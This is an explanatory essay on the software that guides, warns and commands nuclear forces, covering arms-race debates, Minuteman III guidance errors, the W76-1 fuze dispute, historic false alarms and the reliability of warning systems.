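# Software for guiding and controlling nuclear weapons: is it becoming an arms race in space and cyberspace?

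## What the software does and what would count as an arms race

Nuclear forces depend on software at almost every step, from detecting an attack to detonating a warhead. Software steers missiles, searches sensor data for incoming ones, carries orders, operates satellites and directs the interceptors that try to shoot missiles down. The United States, Russia and China are all modernising these systems, and officials and commentators often call this an arms race that has moved into space and computer networks.

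It is hard to establish whether they are right. During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's silos, bomber bases and submarine yards from orbit and count what it saw. Satellite photographs don't show changes in software. Two missiles that look identical may carry guidance code written ten years apart, and a government can double the speed of its warning software without any change visible from orbit. Most of the public record concerns the United States, which publishes budgets, handbooks and congressional testimony. Russia and China publish much less.

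### Five kinds of software

Guidance software is the set of programs and data that compute a missile's position and steer it to the point where it releases its warheads. A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes and the warheads coast from there, so most of the aiming happens early. Instruments on board measure acceleration and rotation. The computer adds up those measurements to calculate the missile's position and speed, compares them with the planned path, and corrects the thrust. Fuzing software sets the moment of detonation near the target. These programs govern accuracy, which planners state as circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which they expect half the warheads to land.

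Warning software takes in data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and from ground radars, which track objects after the engines stop. It has to distinguish a missile attack from a space launch, a natural heat source or a faulty component. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, divides the American process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Operators look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, before they fully trust a report. Software collects and matches the data, but the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, judges whether North America is under attack.

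Command software includes the tools for planning nuclear operations, the links that let leaders confer, and the encryption and message systems that carry orders to the crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control explains that only the president can authorise nuclear use in the United States, and that military advisers must then pass on and carry out the order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement: a valid order must always get through, and an accident or an unauthorised person must never be able to cause a launch. These requirements conflict because any safeguard against false orders can also fail and block a valid one.

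Warning and command make up most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. NC3 is made up of many systems rather than one big program. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 individual ground, air and space systems, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts over 100 in the US Air Force alone. Engineers added them over decades for different services and purposes.

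Satellite-operation software keeps each spacecraft in its orbit and pointed the right way, schedules its work, and sends its data to the ground. The two American constellations that matter most for nuclear forces are the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detects missile launches, and Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), a set of communications satellites hardened against attack. AEHF serves nuclear and conventional forces, so both depend on the same control software.

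Missile-defence control software uses radar and satellite tracks to predict where a warhead will be, chooses which interceptors to fire and when, and sends them corrections in flight. Much of the difficulty is in telling a warhead from the decoys and debris around it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American warning radars also serve missile defence. Better tracking code written for warning may therefore also improve the defence, and a rival cannot easily tell which purpose motivated the work.

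### One launch from start to finish

Suppose a state fires a single intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at a rival whose equipment resembles America's. Guidance software steers the missile for the first few minutes. Within minutes of liftoff, one of the rival's infrared satellites detects the missile's heat, and satellite-operation software sends the data to a ground station. Warning software matches the signal against known launch sites and estimates where the missile is heading.

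Then the engines burn out and the heat fades. Ground radars pick up the object as it comes over their horizon, and a correlation program checks whether the radar track and the infrared report belong to the same event. If they do, the warning commander's assessment goes to the president, the defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer over an emergency conference call. Meanwhile, missile-defence software computes an intercept from many of the same tracks.

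If the president orders retaliation, command software encodes the order and sends it simultaneously by landline, relay aircraft and satellite to crews in silos, bombers and submarines. The crews confirm that the order is genuine, then fire. Guidance software in the retaliating missile then steers it toward the attacker.

An ICBM can cross between continents in less than thirty minutes, and all of these steps use up part of that time. A slow program early on leaves less time for the people at the end, and an early error can reach the president looking like a confirmed fact. Time is shortest under launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says leaders would then have only minutes, though in other crises they might have days or weeks.

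### Deterrence and stability

How quickly a president must decide whether to retaliate depends on which weapons would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with submarines hidden at sea can wait for an incoming missile to land, find out what it was, and then respond, provided the order can still reach the submarines. Second-strike capability therefore depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as much as on the weapons.

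Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. The Department of Defense's list of typical targets consists mainly of silos, bomber bases, submarine bases and command centres, but also includes air-defence sites. Several kinds of software affect counterforce. Better guidance makes a silo easier to destroy, better warning gives its owner a chance to launch the missile before the silo is hit, and better missile defence could intercept missiles that the first strike missed.

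Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, define strategic stability as the condition in which rivals deter one another and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. This definition leaves out peacetime build-ups, so on a strict reading two states could spend heavily on rival programmes for decades and still count as stable, as long as neither gained a rational incentive to use nuclear weapons.

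PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes as its baseline a formula from Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator, in which there is no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Crisis stability is high when neither side in a confrontation feels much pressure to strike before the other does. Arms race stability is high when neither side has much incentive in peacetime to answer the other's forces by building more or better ones. Combined with Trinkunas and Lin's definition, this makes strategic stability a condition in which no nuclear rival sees an advantage in striking first or in a rapid build-up.

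Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, defines strategic stability more broadly in New Paradigms Forum's *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, extending it to the incentives that major powers have to use any military coercion directly against each other. He also recalls contributing to a book on the subject in which each author seemed to use a different definition. If one great power shot down another's satellite with a conventional weapon, stability in Ford's sense would already have failed, but in Warner's sense it would have failed only if the attack gave someone a reason to use nuclear weapons or build more of them.

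### Replacement, spying and acceleration

People use the word "race" for at least three kinds of behaviour in this field, and arguments about whether a race exists often depend on which one the speaker means.

One is replacement. Much American NC3 equipment is old. Cortino and Murphy date its last significant upgrade to the 1980s, and the E-4B, the president's flying command post, descends from aircraft that the Air Force received in the 1970s. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026), on strategic forces, reports a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that operating and modernising US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The Budget Office's estimate for NC3 alone was $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. These sums are large, but a government would have to replace a fifty-year-old aircraft whatever its rivals did.

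Another is mutual spying. Rovner (2020) argues in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* that states compete in computer networks largely to steal secrets and exploit them for relative advantage. RUSI's *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* gives his fuller list, which includes sabotage and placing assets in advance to collect intelligence during a conflict. Rovner calls parts of this a race to collect more and better information and to use it. But states also spy on each other when neither is building anything new, and successful spying may calm a government as easily as alarm it.

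The remaining kind of behaviour is reciprocal acceleration, in which each side speeds up because the other did. Only this is an arms race in the strict sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) takes its test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 required that the military spending of two or more states grow abnormally fast at the same time, and that the rivalry, rather than domestic forces, cause the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. By this test, a state that modernises its forces with a particular rival in mind is not necessarily in an arms race.

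Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, argued that close attention to a rival does not amount to an arms race either. The United States and the Soviet Union had each named the other as principal adversary, followed each other's arms programmes almost desperately, and watched their place in the military balance, but he did not think this was enough. He thought domestic habit explained much of what the Soviet Union built. Soviet planners worked to five-year cycles and, in his view, reacted far more to the overall level of American effort than to any single American weapon. Gray was writing against critics who warned that each new American missile would provoke a Soviet answer, so his doubts about action and reaction also supported his side of a budget dispute. Even so, he concluded that a race existed, with the Soviet Union running while the United States jogged.

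Gray accepted that action and reaction did operate at two levels, in total defence budgets and in the narrow tactical answers that forces devise to specific enemy weapons. Software changes mostly belong at the tactical level. A programmer who teaches a defence system to ignore a new decoy is reacting directly to a rival, but the cost may never be visible in a national budget. Wallace's spending test could therefore miss a real software race. It could also indicate a race where none exists, because the published figures combine software and hardware. For example, the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2026 included $1.8 billion for the E-4B's successor and $1.3 billion for the satellites that will follow AEHF, and both sums include software.

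Better evidence of an arms race would be a government bringing forward, enlarging or redirecting a programme because it had learned of a rival's work, and the rival then making a similar move. Documents and testimony sometimes reveal such a sequence. Without them, other states may be unable to tell replacement from acceleration, and a state that fears the worst may speed up its own programme in response to maintenance. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe.

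### How code differs from missiles

Copying software costs almost nothing compared with building another missile, so one improvement in guidance code can spread through a whole force without new launchers. Because the code is written for particular instruments on a particular missile, a stolen copy is probably more useful as a description of the weapon than as a program to run.

Code is also quick to change, at least in principle. The Air Force plans to begin replacing its Minuteman III missiles in 2029, and the new ones will take years to deploy, whereas a programmer can alter a line of code in an afternoon. Nuclear software seldom changes that fast, because its owners insist on testing and certification, and old hardware limits what they can load. Rivals can observe neither how quickly the software could change nor how quickly it usually does, so the difference between the two worries them.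 It also complicates treaties, since an inspector who counted every launcher correctly would still not know what software ran inside them.

Warning software is also harder to trust than guidance software. Engineers can fire a test missile and measure where it lands, but nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack. Trinkunas and Lin make this point about artificial intelligence tools, which have very few real nuclear events to learn from, but it also applies to ordinary warning software. A country may not know how well its own warning software works, and its rivals know even less.

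That uncertainty ought to slow everyone down, but competition can have the opposite effect because testing is one of the easiest things to cut when a schedule slips. Scharre gives an example from aviation. Under schedule pressure, the American V-22 tiltrotor programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Nuclear warning software that went into service half-tested might show no fault until it falsely reported an attack.

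## How guidance and fuzing software changes what a missile can destroy

A warhead's accuracy largely determines whether it can destroy a hardened target, such as a silo built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, or only something as large as a city. Guidance software is only one of several things that affect accuracy, and most public accounts don't separate its role from the others.

### Steering without an outside signal

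Most long-range ballistic missiles rely on inertial guidance, which uses instruments inside the missile to calculate its position from a known starting point. Three accelerometers measure acceleration along perpendicular axes. Gyroscopes detect rotation, and motors respond to their signals by holding the accelerometers' platform in a fixed orientation while the missile turns around it. The computer adds up the accelerations over time to get velocity, adds up the velocities to get position, and uses the result to steer the missile.

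An enemy can't jam inertial guidance, because it needs no radio signal. For the same reason, nothing outside the missile can correct it, so it must start with exact information about where it is and which way it faces. According to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*, crews had to rotate each of the first Minuteman missiles in its silo until it faced its target, using angles that surveyors had measured between the North Star and concrete markers outside. Later versions carried a gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation.

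Missiles are harder to guide accurately from a submarine, because it moves and its exact position and velocity are uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) discusses using navigation satellites to correct submarine-launched missiles, but warns that the satellites might then become a weak point.

The three main stages of Minuteman III, the American land-based missile in service since 1970, burn for 180 seconds. A small fourth stage, designed to aim several warheads at separate targets, operates for another 440 seconds. The warheads coast for the rest of the roughly 35-minute flight.

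Small guidance errors made during the burn grow while the warhead coasts. Suppose an accelerometer reads high by 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of normal gravity, during a 200-second burn. At the end of the burn, the computed velocity is wrong by 0.2 metres per second and the computed position by 20 metres. If the warhead then coasts for 1,500 seconds, the velocity error alone carries it roughly 300 metres off course. The exact figure depends on the trajectory.

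### Instruments, models and arithmetic

Some of the error comes from the instruments. Friction in a gyroscope's bearings makes it drift, so Minuteman's designers floated the spinning rotor on a thin layer of hydrogen. Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead American missile that entered service in 1986, had a much more elaborate guidance unit with 19,000 parts. *Missile Guidance System*, a page on an enthusiasts' website, attributes about 1 per cent of the missile's total inaccuracy to drift in that unit, but gives no source. If the figure is roughly right, better gyroscopes would have made Peacekeeper hardly any more accurate.

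Inaccurate models of the physical world also cause errors. An accelerometer doesn't measure gravity, so the computer has to add it from a stored model of the Earth, and gravity varies slightly from place to place. Designers also have to predict the wind and air density that a warhead will meet on re-entry, long after guidance has ended. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that American test missiles flew over the Pacific to Kwajalein, in the Marshall Islands, whereas missiles fired at the Soviet Union would have flown over the Arctic. Tests on the Pacific route were not necessarily a good guide to gravity on the Arctic one.

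The guidance computer also introduces errors because its program has to approximate. It stores each number to a limited number of digits and can do only so many calculations each second. These limits were severe on early missiles. The first Minuteman's computer had 2,727 words of memory, about 8 kilobytes, for program and data together, and performed at most 12,800 additions a second. Minuteman III's computer had 14,137 words, and programmers still dropped features to save 47 words.

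Better software can reduce errors that come from a missile's instruments or its model of the Earth's gravity. If engineers know that an accelerometer always reads slightly high, the program can subtract the excess. Engineers can also load a better gravity map into the missile's memory. A missile may therefore become more accurate without new instruments, and a claim that software improved it could refer to cleaner code, better calibration or better gravity data.

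### From accuracy to the chance of destruction

Circular error probable (CEP) tells planners how far warheads tend to miss. To turn it into the chance that one warhead destroys a hardened target, the open literature generally uses this formula:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and the circular error probable (CEP) is the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. If warheads scatter around the aim point in a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the share landing farther away than R is exp(−R²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Because half land outside the CEP, this share equals (1/2)^((R/CEP)²). If R is twice the CEP, one warhead in sixteen lands too far away to destroy the target.

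The table uses invented numbers that describe no real weapon or silo. R is 200 metres throughout.

| CEP | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% |
| 200 m | 50% |
| 100 m | 94% |
| 50 m | over 99.9% |

Cutting the CEP from 200 to 100 metres turns an even chance of destroying the target into a probable success. Halving it again to 50 metres adds only about six percentage points, so accuracy programmes matter most in the middle of the CEP range.

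R increases with roughly the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so halving the CEP does about as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. In a Congressional Budget Office example, reducing the CEP from 1,200 to 600 feet raised the chance of destroying a silo from under 50 per cent to almost 90 per cent. The formula gives nearly the same result, since a missile with a 90 per cent chance at 600 feet would have a 44 per cent chance at 1,200.

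The formula applies to a warhead that arrives and works. If one missile in five fails, the 94 per cent in the table falls to 75 per cent. An attacker also cannot make up for poor accuracy simply by firing more warheads at each silo, because one warhead's explosion can destroy others arriving nearby, an effect called fratricide.

The inputs are also uncertain. No one has exposed a modern silo to a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so R is an estimate, and there are too few test flights to determine the CEP precisely. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that Soviet missiles with a nominal accuracy of 600 feet could be expected to destroy over 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles. Allowing for these uncertainties, it found a 5 per cent chance that the attack would destroy only 75 per cent, leaving about 250 missiles for retaliation rather than 100.

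### Minuteman III and the Senate vote of 1974

In January 1974 James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, announced that American war plans would include limited nuclear strikes. According to *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, he did not find the threat to destroy Soviet cities plausible, because the Soviet Union would destroy American ones in return. He wanted the option of striking selected military targets, including missile silos, but doubted that the existing missiles were accurate enough. He joked to Congress that the United States could devastate Eniwetok, an atoll near the end of its Pacific test range, but was much less confident about targets in the Soviet Union.

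That month he approved $77 million for improved Minuteman guidance, a more powerful warhead called the Mark 12A, and research on a re-entry vehicle that could manoeuvre on its final approach. Congress had blocked earlier attempts to improve missile accuracy, and in September 1972 the Senate had resolved that the United States should not seek a unilateral first-strike advantage by developing counterforce weapons. Opponents feared that missiles accurate enough to destroy silos in retaliation could also destroy them in a surprise attack, and that Soviet leaders might respond by building more missiles or, in a crisis, by firing first.

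Senator Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat, led the opposition. He suggested that the administration was breaking its promise not to seek a first-strike capability. Schlesinger answered that accurate missiles would not give Washington that capability and would restore deterrence in the face of the Soviet build-up. Walter LaBerge, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, argued more narrowly that small numbers of missiles with the new guidance would not help in a pre-emptive strike, and that only a force much larger than the existing one could raise the question.

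In June, McIntyre proposed an amendment to bar all three projects until the president certified that arms talks had failed to control the deployment of missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Senate debated the effect on accuracy in closed session for over two hours, then rejected the amendment 49 to 37.

The Command Data Buffer, another Minuteman project, caused less controversy. It let launch crews retarget their missiles from the control centre, which took much less time than before. It did not improve accuracy, but it made selective strikes more practical, so senators worried about counterforce arguably had as much reason to question it.

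Schlesinger's successor, Donald Rumsfeld, postponed production of the Mark 12A and told Congress that the delay showed American restraint. He later told senior colleagues that he had wanted to avoid another fight before the 1976 election. Production began that December, and by the end of the decade the Air Force had put the warhead on 300 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs. According to the Department of Defense, an improved guidance system also roughly doubled the missile's accuracy. By the cube-root rule, that was equivalent to about an eightfold increase in explosive power. The Mark 12A increased explosive power a little more than twofold, from 170 to 375 kilotons.

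It is unclear how much of the gain came from software. The official history attributes it to the guidance system as a whole, and the Congressional Budget Office listed a single CEP for each American missile, with no breakdown. New instruments, a better gravity model and better code would all have produced the same visible result, a smaller average miss.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates partly support both sides of the Senate debate. It calculated that a first strike by 550 Minuteman IIIs with improved accuracy would destroy about 43 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles, or 64 per cent if every Minuteman III carried the new warhead. Hundreds of Soviet missiles would have survived, as LaBerge's argument implied. But the same calculation for 300 MX missiles, the more accurate planned successor that became Peacekeeper, gave about 92 per cent, which was much closer to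 the disarming force that McIntyre feared.

### Two errors in the replacement code

The next major change to Minuteman III's guidance offers better evidence about the effect of software, because the inertial instruments stayed the same. In the early 1990s the Air Force proposed a $4.6 billion replacement in two phases. The first, at $1.8 billion, would replace the computer and other electronics, which the Air Force expected to deteriorate. The second, at $2.8 billion, would install better inertial instruments to match Peacekeeper's accuracy.

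GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, found too little evidence to justify starting to replace the guidance electronics. The existing guidance sets had been growing more reliable in flight for several years. GAO was also unsure that new instruments were needed, because the Pentagon had not decided how many weapons able to destroy hardened targets the country needed. The Pentagon disagreed, citing engineering judgement and its experience with the older Minuteman II. The Air Force later replaced the electronics and kept the old inertial unit.

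After seven test flights, accuracy did not match expectations, according to *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The Air Force traced the problem mainly to two errors in the guidance software.

One concerned the precision of the arithmetic. In some navigation calculations, the program truncated numbers that its designers had intended it to round. Truncation drops the extra digits, so 2.7 becomes 2, whereas rounding gives the nearest value, 3. With positive numbers, truncation never gives an answer that is too high, so the errors build up in one direction. A program that does 10,000 additions and truncates each result loses an average of half a unit in the last digit each time, or about 5,000 units in all. Rounding errors fall on both sides and mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 30 units. DOT&E also reported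 that some of the guidance calculations needed better approximations.

The other error was a small velocity bias in the calculations that set the angle of the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, at release. The CEP formula does not account for bias because it assumes that warheads scatter around the aim point. In the invented example, where R is 200 metres and the scatter has a CEP of 100 metres, the chance of destruction is 94 per cent. If the centre of the scatter is 200 metres to one side of the aim point, the chance falls to about 41 per cent. The real shortfall was much smaller, and DOT&E described accuracy as slightly below the requirement.

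DOT&E still judged the new system more effective than the old one, because better reliability outweighed the lost accuracy. For example, a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and then has an 83 per cent chance of destroying its target would be about as effective as one that works 80 per cent of the time and then has a 94 per cent chance.

On the test route from California to Kwajalein, the errors reinforced one another. DOT&E thought that on other routes they might have widened the scatter without adding much to the miss. It called the test route's exposure of the problem fortunate. Schlesinger had worried in 1974 that Pacific tests could not predict accuracy over the North Pole, and a fault that appears only on another route could escape them.

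The Air Force corrected the software and had flown it four times when DOT&E reported, twice in fiscal year 2002 and twice in 2003. The tendency to miss along the direction of flight appeared to be gone. But four flights are weak evidence, because a fault that appears in one flight out of five would not show up in four flights about 40% of the time. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1978 that real confidence in a missile's CEP would require many tests after every change to the guidance system, and that the cost made this impractical. *Missile Guidance System* dates full production of the new guidance sets to early 2000, so the Air Force was building them before it had flown the corrected code.

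The Air Force had scrutinised guidance software before this. In 1972 it paid for a study in which Brosius, an engineer at the company that wrote much of Minuteman's software, went through his colleagues' files to see how they had developed the missile's ground and flight programs. The Air Force also required checks that the flight program was correct and contained nothing that could cause an unauthorised launch. Errors in the new software still survived until the flight tests. They were hard to catch by other means, because a program that truncates numbers where it should round them still runs normally, and in this case the missiles still flew. The evidence of a fault came from comparing where the warheads landed with where they should have landed.

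### The W76-1 fuze

A missile can also become better at destroying silos without flying more accurately. The W76-1, a refurbished American warhead for submarine-launched missiles, has a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead detonates. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) explains that the earlier version detonated at a height fixed before launch, while the new fuze can adjust the height during flight to compensate for what would otherwise be a near miss. This raises the share of arriving warheads that destroy a hardened target. Software accounts for only part of this improvement because the fuze is an electromechanical assembly.

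The dispute is over how much changed and whether officials were open about it. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) argued that the modernisation programme had roughly tripled the killing power of existing American ballistic missiles. *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen, 2017) reported that all US submarine warheads could by then destroy hardened targets, up from about 20 per cent a decade earlier. The first paper concluded that other nuclear states would increasingly see the submarines as first-strike weapons rather than a stable means of retaliation.

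The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for warheads, said the refurbishment provided no new military capabilities. This mattered politically because the Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to add any to its nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon's budget documents for fiscal year 2016 had described the fuze as adding "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine-launched missiles. According to Physics Today, the agency's spokesperson declined to comment on the three analysts' article.

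Older American statements were just as direct. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favours nuclear restraint, collected several in a post written before deliveries of the refurbished warhead were due to begin in September 2007. According to the Energy Department's 1997 plan, the new fuze was meant to let the W76 use the greater accuracy of the Trident D5 missile. Rear Admiral George Nanos, then in charge of the Navy's submarine missile programme, wrote that the old fuze could not place the explosion at the right height to threaten anything except urban and industrial targets. He added that with a modified fuze and the D5's accuracy, the warhead could meet the missile's original requirement for hardened targets.

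Britain, which uses the same missile and re-entry vehicle, denied that anything significant had changed. Des Browne, the defence secretary, told the BBC that the new fuze was not an upgrade and merely made the system work at its maximum efficiency. In 2016 the Ministry of Defence said that the old part was becoming obsolete and that the warhead's destructive power was unchanged. That last statement is consistent with what Kristensen and his co-authors claimed, since a fuze can improve the odds of destroying a silo without increasing the warhead's yield.

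The claim of "no new military capabilities" may also be defensible on a narrow reading. The Navy already had a higher-yield warhead, the W88, that could destroy hardened targets, so the force as a whole could not attack any new kind of target, but it had many more warheads that could attack hardened ones. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Navy's improvement was partly meant to compensate for the 2005 retirement of Peacekeeper, the country's main silo-destroying missile.

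The official record therefore supports the 2017 claim of an increase much better than it supports a threefold one. The factor of three depends on outside estimates of accuracy, reliability and silo strength, and the Congressional Budget Office's older warning that nobody knows how a silo would withstand a real attack still applies. The jump from 20 per cent to all warheads also exaggerates the change, because it classes warheads as either capable or incapable when each has some chance of success. But the agency's denial was about categories and included no competing figures, so outsiders had little to compare with the estimate.

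### What outsiders know about other missiles

American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy in the 1970s were rough. Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that the Soviet Union had achieved, or soon would achieve, accuracies of 500 to 700 metres with its land-based missiles, though he said the figures might be a little optimistic. The Congressional Budget Office, working from public sources because the official estimates were secret, used 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) for the newest Soviet missiles and between half a nautical mile and a full one for older missiles. It calculated that a future generation accurate to 600 feet would raise the share of American land-based missiles destroyed in a Soviet attack from about 40 per cent to over 90. Better software could provide part of such an improvement.

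Neither Russia nor China publishes a counterpart to DOT&E's reports, so figures for the accuracy of their current missiles are mostly outside estimates or claims that nobody independent can check. Both countries' missiles have very likely become more accurate since 1978, given how much cheaper computing has become, but the size of the gains and the part software played in them are not public.

The United States also keeps secret the guidance code for Sentinel, the land-based missile due to replace Minuteman III. Sentinel has not yet entered service, so its software has no operational record. The Minuteman case suggests checking the test reports for how often the Air Force flies the final code before it builds missiles in quantity, and whether it tests that code on more than one route.

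## Warning and command software, from the sensor to the order

Test flights exposed the errors in Minuteman's guidance code, but the operators of a warning system have no equivalent test. When a screen shows incoming missiles, they have a few minutes to decide whether the missiles are real.

### The minutes available

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on where the missiles come from and their path. Missiles fired from a submarine or a neighbouring country may leave only a few minutes. The political scientist Nathan Orlando estimates that hypersonic weapons could cut the time to three minutes, according to a Russian news report on his article (RTVI, *Американский Think Tank*).

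Since the 1970s, American systems have automatically sorted infrared signals by comparing them with the patterns that missile launches make. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false reports from sunlight and fires, but it also makes faint launches harder to detect, so operators may learn of a real launch late.

If the signal looks like an attack, officers hold a series of conference calls that follow a script. The early calls only assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, officers hold a "missile attack conference" to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response with the president and senior commanders. They hold another conference to oversee the sending of any order.

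The president chooses from prepared options. A military aide carries the plans in a briefcase known as the football, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card known as the biscuit. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. Aircraft trailing long antennas send it to submerged submarines by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Crews check the message against codes in sealed packets, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks. Hays says the designers intended these locks to slow the process down.

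No government publishes a timetable for these steps. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied command systems for decades, estimated that American warning crews had about three minutes to make their first assessment. He also estimated that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order. The table shows the result of subtracting his estimates from the two ends of Hays's range.

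| | 30 minutes' warning | 15 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Conference, briefing and decision | 22 | 7 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |

Finding the president and getting him onto the call would take some of the time in the middle row. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide, which is close to the lower figure.

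These limits apply only to launch on warning. According to Hays, American plans also allow for launching after the first warheads explode, and perhaps after the whole attack is over. The government deliberately leaves its preference unclear so that an attacker can't count on catching missiles in their silos. But unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile launched on a false warning can't be recalled, and crews can't disable it in flight.

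### Faults in the sensors and faults behind them

On 5 October 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. According to RTVI, it had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and the system mistook it for a more recent pulse reflected by something much nearer. The radar station corrected the report before NORAD told the president.

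On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The attack was a training scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none of the sites had detected a launch. The alarm got as far as a threat assessment conference, but nobody called a missile attack conference. NORAD later built a separate testing site to keep exercise data off the live system.

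The false alarms of June 1980 came from a failed computer chip in a communications device. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines, and each contained a field for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros. The chip started turning some of the zeros into twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 220, and bomber crews started their engines. Operators became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. NORAD's sensors detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later. Engineers then removed the missile count from the test messages and added checks for corrupted data, which the original design lacked.

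On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames, and its software reported with the highest level of confidence that five American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. By most accounts, including his own, he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, though Orlando writes that he did nothing. Orlando also believes that the Soviet leadership would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine. That is hard to establish, because Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the missiles and several people stood between Petrov and a launch order.

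Hays treats the Pentagon's guidance to look for two independent sources as a response to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The guidance protects against the errors of 1960 and 1983, since the Moon can fool a radar but not an infrared satellite. It offers much less protection against the faults of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors worked properly and the error arose in the computers and lines that carried their reports. A training scenario can imitate a satellite report and a radar report at the same time, so the two sources would appear to agree. Officers found the truth by checking with the sensor sites, which they could do because the sites still had people who could read their own data.

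People can also misjudge something real that a warning system detects. In January 1995 Russian radars spotted a scientific rocket, built to study the northern lights, rising off the coast of Norway. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

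### What an alarm proves

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm every 100,000 days, or about 270 years. (These numbers are invented.) If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is really under way also depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

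P(attack, given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here d is the chance of detecting a real attack, f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, and p, the prior, is the chance of an attack on a given day.

If the prior probability of an attack on a calm day is 1 in 10 million, 10 billion such days would include 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and produce 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though the system is right on almost every day it operates.

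If the chance of an attack on any given day of a severe crisis is 1 in 1,000, then over a million such days the system would detect 990 attacks and give about 10 false alarms, so 99 per cent of its alarms would signal real attacks. If someone tampered with the system so that it gave a false alarm every 1,000 days, the same million days would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 50 per cent of all alarms would be real.

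| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 days | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 days | 99% |
| Crisis, system tampered with | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 days | 50% |

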